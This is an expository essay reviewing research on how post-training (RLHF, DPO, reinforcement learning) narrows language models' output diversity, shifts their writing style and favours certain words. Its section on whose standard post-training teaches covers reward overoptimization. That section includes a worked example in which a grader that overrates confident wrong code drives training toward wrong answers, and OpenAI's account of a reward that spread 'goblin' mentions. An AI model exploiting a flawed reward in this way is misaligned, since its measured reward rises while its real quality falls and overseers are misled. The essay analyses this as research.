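### When a minority preference disappears

Many questions have no right answer, and people disagree about which answer they like. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) think a model should then give each answer in proportion to the preferences the reward model has learned. If 51% of judges prefer one of two answers, the model should give that answer 51% of the time. Maximising reward without a penalty would make it give the majority's answer every time.

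A KL penalty prevents this but introduces a different bias. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the share of judges who prefer it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the first of two answers 90% of the time, but 60% of judges prefer the second. The products are 0.36 and 0.06, so the trained model still gives the first answer 86% of the time. In the extreme case, where the starting model gives one of the answers zero probability, the trained model never gives it, whatever the judges prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse".

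The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution, that training finds the exact optimum, and that the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. It therefore shows that better reward data would not remove the bias. But complete collapse requires a starting probability of exactly zero, which a language model never assigns to an answer. When the probability is above zero, the starting model's preference distorts the result without eliminating the minority.

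Xiao and colleagues say that collapse nevertheless occurs in practice. They drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. They suggest that differences in length may explain the uneven probabilities, because longer responses usually have much lower probabilities.

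This weakens the evidence that minority opinions had disappeared. Both responses might express the same opinion in different words, and a model can express an opinion often even if each wording is very rare. To measure how often, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express it. Training also barely changed the Llama model in the experiment at $\beta = 1$, where its measured KL from the starting model was only 0.01. Most of the imbalance must therefore have come from the starting model. This fits the theory of Xiao and colleagues, but it means that post-training preserved the imbalance rather than creating it.

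### Uneven updates in direct preference optimization

DPO works on pairs of answers, and its formula looks symmetrical between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that its slopes are not. If $L$ is the quantity that DPO minimises, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi(y_w)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi(y_l)}\right| = \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)}$$

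This happens because the formula contains the logs of the two probabilities, and a log is steeper for smaller numbers. *AdaDPO* (2026) gives the example of a preferred answer with a probability of 0.10 and a rejected one with 0.02. The slope for the preferred answer is a fifth of the slope for the rejected one, and it keeps shrinking as the preferred answer becomes more likely. Ma and colleagues conclude that DPO mostly pushes down rejected answers, whereas proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF method, puts more weight on the preferred ones.

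These slopes describe changes in probability, but training changes probabilities indirectly, by changing the model's parameters. If every answer had its own raw score, a DPO step would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score by the same amount. The imbalance therefore depends partly on whether one measures probabilities or raw scores.

Equal but opposite changes in score can still make answers that nobody compared more likely. Suppose the preferred answer has a probability of 1%, the rejected one 30% and all others together 69%. Raising the first score by 1 and lowering the second by 1 changes these to about 3%, 13% and 83%. The other answers gain 86% of the probability that the rejected answer loses, divided in proportion to their existing probabilities. If one of them was already the model's most likely answer, it gains the most, even though no judge chose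 it.

How much this matters depends on where the pairs come from. Ma and colleagues simulated a model with 100 possible answers. When they drew pairs evenly from all 100, DPO's strongest updates sometimes fell on answers far from both the model's usual output and the judges' favourites. DPO and PPO behaved similarly when the pairs came from the model's current output. The theory also assumes that changing one answer's score hardly affects the others, which is doubtful for answers that share most of their words.

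### Benefits of concentrating

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that mode-seeking training made models forget less, even though it seems likely to make them forget more, since it can abandon some of what a model used to do. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to eight billion parameters on one task at a time, such as following exact instructions or solving arithmetic puzzles, and then tested them on other tasks. Reinforcement learning generally matched or beat fine-tuning on the new task and lowered performance on other tasks much less. Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers sometimes improved instruction following more, but it caused even more forgetting.

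Chen and colleagues explain the result with a small simulation. The target has an old peak, which stands for the model's existing knowledge, and a new peak for the task. If the model is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. In that case reverse KL forgets slightly more, losing 0.70 of the model's overlap with the old peak compared with 0.64 for forward KL. If the model has two peaks, reverse KL can move one to the new task and leave the other almost unchanged. Forward KL takes probability from the old peak to cover the new one faster, and loses 0.12 of the overlap. They think a real language model is more like the model with two peaks.

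The training data may matter more than the direction of the KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if a model mixes old and new behaviour, and forward KL trains it only on new examples, the best weight for the old behaviour is zero, because a perfect match to those examples would contain no old behaviour. Adding old examples would change what the model is trained to match. Chen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data, and that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their tests. Both findings suggest that the main protection against forgetting comes from training on the model's own recent answers.

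These results don't contradict the evidence of narrowing, because a model can retain its abilities on many tasks and still give fewer kinds of answer to each prompt. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always protect old abilities. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowers a model's success over many attempts, the model often also severely forgets earlier skills.

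Mode-seeking penalties also tend to produce better scores. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The researchers think the forward penalty probably kept the model's choices more random than is useful for mathematics. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared the two directions for a penalty that keeps the model close to the version that generated its training samples. Over three runs of each, training was more stable with forward KL but reached higher final performance with reverse KL.

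Neither result shows that concentrating on a few kinds of answer is better for every use. When a request has many good answers, the average reward can rise even as the model stops giving most of them, because the reward scores each answer separately, regardless of whether the model has given it before.

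## How much variety is lost, at which stage, and is the loss worth it?

To measure how much variety post-training removes, researchers need samples from one model before and after each stage. Karouzos and colleagues collected these samples from 13 published versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model.

### Three routes from one base model

The 13 versions are the base model and its descendants along three routes:

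- For Think, the developers fine-tuned the base model on worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- For Instruct, they used the same three methods with different data. They began from the fine-tuned Think model and fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples without written-out reasoning, including answers from several GPT models.
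- For RL-Zero, which skips fine-tuning and DPO, they trained six versions with different rewards and lengths of training.

The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, mathematics, TruthfulQA, instruction following, story writing and conversation, some of it on contested topics. Each version answered each prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6, and the comparison left out Think's reasoning. The developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model. Using 0.6 instead cut its variety by about 11%, so the comparison slightly understates how much variety post-training removed.

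The main measure of variety uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If $e_i$ is the vector for answer $i$ and there are $K$ answers, the average distance between them is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The first measure is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. The second uses the same vectors to estimate the number of different answers. For 16 answers of two unrelated kinds, the estimate is 2 if there are eight of each, but only about 1.3 if 15 are of one kind. The third measure counts distinct words and phrases, and the fourth estimates how often the answers contradict one another.

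### Losses at each stage

The table shows the change in average distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's distance.

| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during fine-tuning, when it learned to imitate two related teachers. Instruct's fine-tuning started from that narrowed model and recovered 24 of the 62 points lost. DPO then removed most of that gain. Both routes use the same methods in the same order, so the methods alone can't explain where the loss occurs. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, and suggest that DPO removed little variety from Think because little was left.

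The choice of fine-tuning data had more effect on when variety was lost than on how much was lost, since both routes ended with about a third of the original variety. But each route is a single training run, and the two fine-tuning sets differ in much more than the number of teachers.

Most versions of RL-Zero learned little, so its 93% is weaker evidence for skipping the first two stages than it looks. On GSM8K, they answered 50% to 61% of the problems correctly on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The clearest exception is a version trained for longer on code, which raised the score on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its 16 answers were on average slightly further apart than the base model's, but its correct answers were closer together, at 0.071 compared with 0.123. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have narrowed the answers it rewarded even in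 this version.

Think's answers might also resemble one another because it reasons before answering. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made it answer directly. They report that this lowered accuracy and recovered no variety, which would mean that the narrowing comes from the model's weights rather than from the reasoning format. Their detailed results support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. On a set of Reddit posts, the average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Because the summaries also got worse, beating a human-written reference 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, much of the recovered variety may not have been worth having.

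### Removing errors and narrowing the correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues also measured the distance between correct answers only, to separate the harmless loss of wrong answers from other losses. For example, if the distance between all answers falls by 0.10 and the distance between correct ones falls by 0.06, about 60% of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest comes from removing errors. The table applies this calculation to the distances they report for the base model and the finished Instruct model.

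| Test | All answers | Correct answers | Share due to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

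The paper's own summary gives narrowing a lower share of the loss on several tests, with 83% on IFEval and 57 to 64% on mathematics. The largest difference is on MBPP, where the summary's figure of 38% doesn't fit the distances. In both sets of figures, removing errors explains nearly all of the loss on HumanEval but very little of it on IFEval.

The HumanEval figure is less reliable than it looks. A problem counts towards the second column only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, and the base model solved very few of these problems, so its correct answers come from a small and probably easy subset. Comparing the syntactic structure of correct programs also shows little narrowing in Instruct on HumanEval (0.590 to 0.593, where 1 means no shared structure), but a clear loss of variety on MBPP (0.927 to 0.693).

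Some narrowing among correct answers is harmless too. If a finished model always lays out a sum in the same way, its solutions become more alike in wording, but users don't lose any method they would miss. We can't tell this apart from the loss of a second way to solve the problem by measuring the average distance between texts.

### Why voting helps one model and not another

Majority voting over 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56.0% to 80.4%. The RL-Zero versions gained 22 to 26 points, while Think gained only 0.4. Voting adds little when the 16 answers are nearly identical. But a single answer from Think was still right more often than a vote over 16 answers from the base model, so the loss of variety did no harm on this test.

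The comparison is fairer between models that have the same accuracy before voting. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero version trained on mathematics both scored about 49% with one answer. Voting added 7 points to Think's score and 15 to RL-Zero's, and RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct answers determines how much a model gains from voting. The effect must be less direct, because voting counts only final answers, so two different solutions that reach 42 both count as votes for 42. The gain depends on whether the wrong answers differ from one another, and models that vary their correct solutions may also vary their wrong answers.

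On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's score, because it selects the most common answer even when that is a misconception. The single answers used for comparison came from greedy decoding, which already favours the likeliest text, so voting had less room to lower the scores. The base model fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, almost as large a drop as Think's (8.6% to 6.9%) and larger than Instruct's (8.1% to 8.0%). These figures give little support to the further claim by Karouzos and colleagues that diversity collapse made the error worse.

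On the same test, the narrowing from post-training also made some true answers too rare to appear in 16 tries. The base model gave at least one true answer in 16 on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct.

### Better stories that resemble one another

The trade-off between variety and win rate was sharpest in story writing. Think and Instruct each won 97.3% of comparisons with the base model, but the estimated number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all of the variety and won about half of their comparisons.

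The winning margin is weak evidence of how good the stories are, because the judge was another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the opponent was a base model that may have failed to produce a proper story. Think's stories lost variety only in meaning. Their words and phrases were much more varied than the base model's, perhaps because the base model repeated itself in long outputs.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked at what changes inside the stories. They cut off human stories partway through and had four versions of the larger Olmo 3 model continue them: the base model and the versions after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The stories were 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a free publishing website. They then compared the continuations with what the human authors had written. These are the results for *The New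 Yorker*:

| Writer | Unevenness of topic changes | Sentences showing conflict | Neutral sentences | Variation in style between stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 20% | 29% | 1 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 47% | 13% | 6.0 |
| After all post-training | 0.081 | 7.5% | 45% | 0.5 |

The first measure is low when a story moves between topics in steps of similar size. Human authors more often stay on one topic and then jump. Fine-tuning and DPO caused most of the changes, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing after them. Part of the first change comes from the prompt, because the base model received only the story, while the other models received an instruction in chat format.

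The finished model also wrote in much the same way whatever kind of story it was continuing. The share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed between the highest and lowest of the three sources by 17.8 percentage points for human authors and 3.3 points for the model. The model therefore lost variety between kinds of story as well as between attempts at the same story.

Li and colleagues argue that post-training does more than calm overwrought prose and make it consistent, as a good editor would. They say the model overshoots, ending further from human emotion than it began, but their percentages don't support this. The base model's share of conflict was 27 points above the human level, while the finished model's was 12.5 points below it. For neutral sentences, the two were equally far from the human level. Post-trained versions of Qwen and Llama also ended fairly close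 to *The New Yorker*'s overall level of conflict and surprise.

Their stronger reply is that, by the overall measure of style, the model moved further from the professionally edited stories in *The New Yorker* at fine-tuning and again at DPO. The study didn't involve readers, so it doesn't show whether anyone enjoys the flatter stories less.

### Tasks that need unpredictability

Some tasks can be judged only by looking at many answers together. If someone asks for a random whole number from 0 to 10, 7 is as good an answer as any other, and a problem appears only when the model keeps giving it. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) used such tasks to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

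The base models already gave 7 more often than any other number. Post-training strengthened this habit, leaving the models roughly ten or more times further from an even spread. The post-trained models' lists of ten numbers looked more even, but because the models avoided repeats. A random list usually has about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. Lists from the post-trained models most often had no repeats, while those from the base models most often had three.

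Predictability is a disadvantage against an opponent. West and Potts had the models play games against a program that could read their probabilities and counter their most likely move. The scores are for the 70-billion-parameter models and show the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
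| Fine-tuned only (Tülu) | −21 | 6 |
| All Tülu stages | −34 | −34 |
| Llama's own post-training | −50 | −38 |

A model with access to other software can easily avoid these failures by calling a random number generator, but there is no similar workaround for writing a poem. For each of four everyday topics, crowdworkers compared 15 four-line poems, five from the base model and five from each of two post-trained models. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, which would happen about 1% of the time if the three models were equally likely to win. Its winning poem on coffee was about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the post-trained models wrote about aroma and morning.

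The judges' preferences had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34), and the base model never won for pleasantness. Its poems had the worst median rank for preference, at 10.5 out of 15, yet one of them came first on one of the four topics. Four topics are too few to estimate how often a base model's poem would come first.

### Similarity between models

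According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts, both when one model answered repeatedly and when different models answered. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also cites work by Wenger and Kenett, in which models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Users could recover some variety by using several models if each had narrowed to a different style, but these results suggest that models narrow in similar ways. *Artificial Hivemind* raised the concern that repeated exposure to similar outputs will make human thought more uniform.

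How similar language models look depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu and Hu, 2026) compared 18 recent models using 25 measures of content and form. It found that their responses were similar in content but differed in vocabulary, structure and how they addressed the user.

They also tested embedding similarity, the basis of the main Olmo measure, against human judgements. It had a correlation of 0.417 with people's judgements of how similar two texts were in meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that matches individual sentences. It had no significant correlation with judgements of form. The Olmo result still stands, but the fall of about two thirds in average embedding distance along two routes may not feel to a reader like a loss of two thirds of the variety.

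Qiu and Hu found that each model's output became less varied between 2024 and 2026, but that models did not become more alike. Of the measures that changed significantly, 17 out of 22 showed less variety within a model, and 14 out of 21 showed more difference between models. The second trend is much less clear, because a split at least that uneven in the same direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time even if the measures were independent, which they probably aren't.

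### A narrow default and a lost ability

A model that usually gives one kind of answer may still give another when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether narrowing a model's default answers also damages this ability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For six such pairs of values, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side at a time.

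Fine-tuned models began taking the trained side by default early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, they became less able to take the other side when instructed to, including on questions about work and family, which the training had left out. Weaker KL penalties made this decline worse under both DPO and RLHF. The decline came later in free-form answers, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

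The models mostly seemed unable, rather than unwilling, to comply. When Dierking and colleagues described a value and asked which of two answers expressed it, the models usually failed on the same questions where they failed to follow the instruction. After a little more training on recognising the answers, Llama 3.1 went from near zero to over 90% on both tasks, while its default stayed largely the same. This quick recovery suggests the earlier training had made the knowledge hard to use without erasing it. However, the two tasks had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other.

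The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, while commercial models learn from many goals at once. The results therefore show that a model with a narrow default can lose the ability to produce other kinds of output, but not how far this has happened in any model people use.

### When the loss is worth it

The case for post-training is good on questions with a correct answer. Karouzos and colleagues associate the view that the collapse is only quality control with Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), and conclude that how far it is right depends on the task. Their mathematics results support this view more than the distances between answers suggest. Given 16 attempts at each geometry problem, the base model found at least one correct answer on 50.3% of problems, compared with 59.7% for Think and 63.3% for Instruct. The narrower models were therefore better with 16 attempts as well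 as with one. The results don't cover hundreds of attempts, where base models have overtaken post-trained ones in other experiments.

Summaries are a similar case. On one set of news articles, Think and Instruct kept only about a fifth of the base model's variety, but GPT-4.1 mini preferred their summaries to a human-written reference over 95% of the time, compared with 27% for the base model's. Someone who wants to know what an article contains needs only one accurate summary.

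Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that variation is good or bad only relative to a task's purpose. The kind of variation also matters. Solutions to an equation can usefully differ in method but should agree on the result. Stories that differ only in vocabulary add little variety, so Think's richer wording doesn't make up for its repeated content.

The defence also works for a single story. Someone who asks for one bedtime story gets a better one from the post-trained model, at least by the automatic judge's scores, and never sees the others it would write. The loss of variety affects people who read many stories. A teacher marking 30 of them could find each one competent and still tire of how similar they are. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which help from AI improved individual stories but made them less varied as a set.

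The usual comparisons can't detect a loss of variety, because the judge sees two stories at a time and picks the better one. A model could win 97% of them with stories that all have much the same plot. To measure how much the loss matters to readers, researchers would have to give them a long run of stories from one model and record whether their ratings fall as they read on. They would also have to shuffle the order, so that a few weak stories couldn't explain the result.

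## Whose standard does post-training teach?

Every training signal, including comparisons of two answers at a time, leaves out part of what makes an answer good. Training raises a model's score on the signal whether or not its answers get better.

Suppose the grader in the coding example overrates confident answers. The common wrong answer sounds confident, so the grader gives it 0.9. Clear code gets 0.7, clumsy code 0.5 and irrelevant answers 0. The table shows the optimum under the usual KL penalty when these scores are the rewards.

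| Weight of the penalty | Common wrong answer | Grader's average score | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| β = 1 | 63% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.2 | 88% | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.05 | over 99% | 0.90 | 0.20 |

At β = 0.2, the wrong answer rises to about 88%, and the true expected score falls below the base model's. Training on the true scores at the same β also gives an average reward of 0.86, so a developer watching only the reward would see no difference.

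The true score rises slightly at first because the grader scores irrelevant answers correctly, and training removes many of them. It then falls as the confident wrong answer replaces correct code. So a flawed grader can look harmless, or even useful, while the model is still close to where it started.

### Too much optimisation

To observe this in real models, researchers need the true scores as well as the grader's, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth, had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

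The smaller models' scores kept climbing, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-N followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the bracket, and both the rise and the fall take more KL.

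Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any distance from the starting model, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the reward model don't have to cause a fall. Suppose its score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. Then, on average, half of any advantage in the reward model's score is real, so choosing higher-scoring answers helps less than expected but never stops helping. The fall means that the noise has some other shape or that the errors are systematic, like the coding grader's bias toward confident answers.

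Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements as the true measure of quality, and correcting for answer length didn't eliminate it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data lets developers go. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

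$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, more optimisation adds no real quality and may reduce it. Their tests, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, fitted the predicted dependence on $M$ closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%.

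Both studies used a model with fixed preferences in place of people. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged model instead of training one, so the formula is a guide to how the limits scale, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop a particular run.

### Goblins

Commercial developers rarely publish their rewards, which makes real cases hard to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception. OpenAI's models were putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and it rose again with GPT-5.4.

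Most mentions of goblins appeared in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent per response as elsewhere. OpenAI had trained Nerdy with a reward specific to that personality. When the company compared answers to the same task, the reward tended to favour those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

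The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. Yet as mentions of the creatures grew with that prompt during training, they grew by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers fine-tune models on answers that models wrote during reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company instructed Codex, its programming tool, not to mention the creatures.

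This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't include the decisive test of training the same model again without the reward. The parallel growth with and without the prompt is still good evidence that the habit spread. No rater had asked for goblins, and no guideline had called for them. OpenAI wanted a playful style, and its reward for playfulness happened to favour a few words.

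### Lighthouse keepers

Models from different companies share some habits. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. More than half had a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels. The 88.3% figure is high partly because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in the stories, but the frequency of lighthouses is remarkable regardless of how the words were chosen.

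Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of Olmo 3 for the words. They were rare in its web text, but 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data had at least one. The share grew from 3.0% of the stories in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno think all the current models have probably trained on preference data containing these words, which would explain why the models share the habit.

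That traces the words to a likely source, but it doesn't explain why they became so common in models' stories. A model that imitated its DPO data would use them in only 8% of its stories. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and that the lighthouse keeper is what remains. They leave testing this to later work.

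Their count also covers only the preferred answers, but DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected ones. If lighthouses appeared in 8% of the preferred stories and 2% of the rejected ones, training would push the model towards writing about lighthouses, but there would be little push if they appeared in 8% of both.

### Words that raters slightly prefer

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the word use of a small Llama model before and after post-training by having both versions continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained model used it 51.4 times. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them significantly more often than the human authors had.

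Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They recruited people from the Global South, mostly from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. The participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

Training could turn even so slight a preference into a strong habit, because a weak KL penalty greatly magnifies small differences in reward.

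But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 of them. The paper's second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 52.4% preference is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the most overused word, participants chose it only 46.6% of the time.

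Repetition can also make a harmless phrase tiresome. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted "rather than" in research papers on language technology. It appeared roughly once per 1,000 words in 2026, about seven times as often as in 2019. Two of the researchers labelled sentences without knowing their source and found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. At that rate, a 7,000-word paper, with about seven uses, has about a 52% chance of containing at least one that annoys a reader. This is consistent with the labels, in which each of the two researchers found an annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers.

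Open reward models favoured the phrase, as did the raters behind open preference datasets. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that training on pairs causes the overuse, because comparing two answers can reward the phrase but can't account for the harm it does across a long text. Some of their results count against a simple version of this conjecture. They had Tülu 3 write papers after each of its three post-training stages, and it used the phrase no more often after preference tuning and reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. GPT-4o used it no more than people writing in 2019 did, while newer GPT and Claude models used it far more. Preference tuning alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the overuse, so the cause probably lies in data or rewards that the companies haven't published.

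*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes a related habit, the pattern "not X, but Y", mainly to training on human feedback. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because its measurements don't compare models before and after that training.

### Prose without a reader

Verifiable rewards remove the reader from the process, because a program checks the output and doesn't score its clarity. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, think this helps explain why recent models' prose is hard to follow.

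The researchers counted features linked to difficult reading in earlier research, such as rare word pairs, strings of three or more nouns, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. All nine of the recent commercial and large open models they tested used more rare word combinations and more of these inanimate subjects than people did. The researchers also translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. Most of the difficult features became less frequent, so the models had been using them where plainer wording was available. Translation makes most text plainer, which would weaken this result, but text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model changed much less.

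In the Olmo family, the effects were smallest in the base model, larger in Instruct and largest in Think. This isn't the order of training, since Instruct came after an early version of Think, so the pattern doesn't show that more reasoning training makes prose worse. Think may have picked up its style from the two models it first learned to imitate.

Clark and colleagues tested one possible cause directly by using reinforcement learning, with a penalty for length, to train a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each event had a shorter and a longer correct wording, differing for example in an optional "that". People use both, and tend to keep the "that" when what follows is hard to predict. Without a KL penalty, any length penalty made the model drop the trained uses of "that" over 98% of the time. The model also began to drop "that" after "sure" and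 "so", which the training hadn't covered. Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted, and only without the KL penalty.

This shows that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that commercial training applies such pressure. The study also measured features that usually make text hard to read, without testing how hard people found it. The trend is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

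### Raters, guidelines and grading models

When people compare a model's answers, their tastes affect the reward. Juzek and Ward point out that raters are often young and live in the Global South, while most of the published complaints about words like "delve" come from the Global North. If the raters' English differs from the critics', a word that seems excessive to the critics may seem normal to the raters. The task could also lead raters to prefer such words, since someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take an impressive word as a sign of quality. No study has separated these explanations.

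Developers also write guidelines on what to look for, which can have unintended effects. One criterion in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, is honesty, defined as knowing what one doesn't know and expressing uncertainty. Its creators generated 256,000 answers and gave the model a randomly chosen principle for each one, such as honesty or helpfulness. Because the principles were random, Zamaraeva and colleagues could show that instructing models to be honest caused them to write "rather than" more often.

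In much of the open data, language models compare the answers. GPT-4 judged the pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o judged 270,000 pairs for Tülu 3 on helpfulness, honesty and two other qualities. Human raters judged the answers in the HelpSteer datasets. A grading model applies a standard it learned from earlier raters and guidelines, so a model trained on its judgments can learn mistakes that nobody chose to teach.

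### Broad appeal and excellence

Even careful raters with a sensible guideline may not teach a model to write excellent prose. Lambert, who has trained models, gives several reasons in *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. Developers balance many goals, and style is harder to measure than most of them. Good writing often takes longer to read, and companies often pay raters per item, so raters have a small incentive to prefer something simpler. Developers also train models to stay neutral on sensitive topics, whereas Lambert thinks the best writing takes a clear position.

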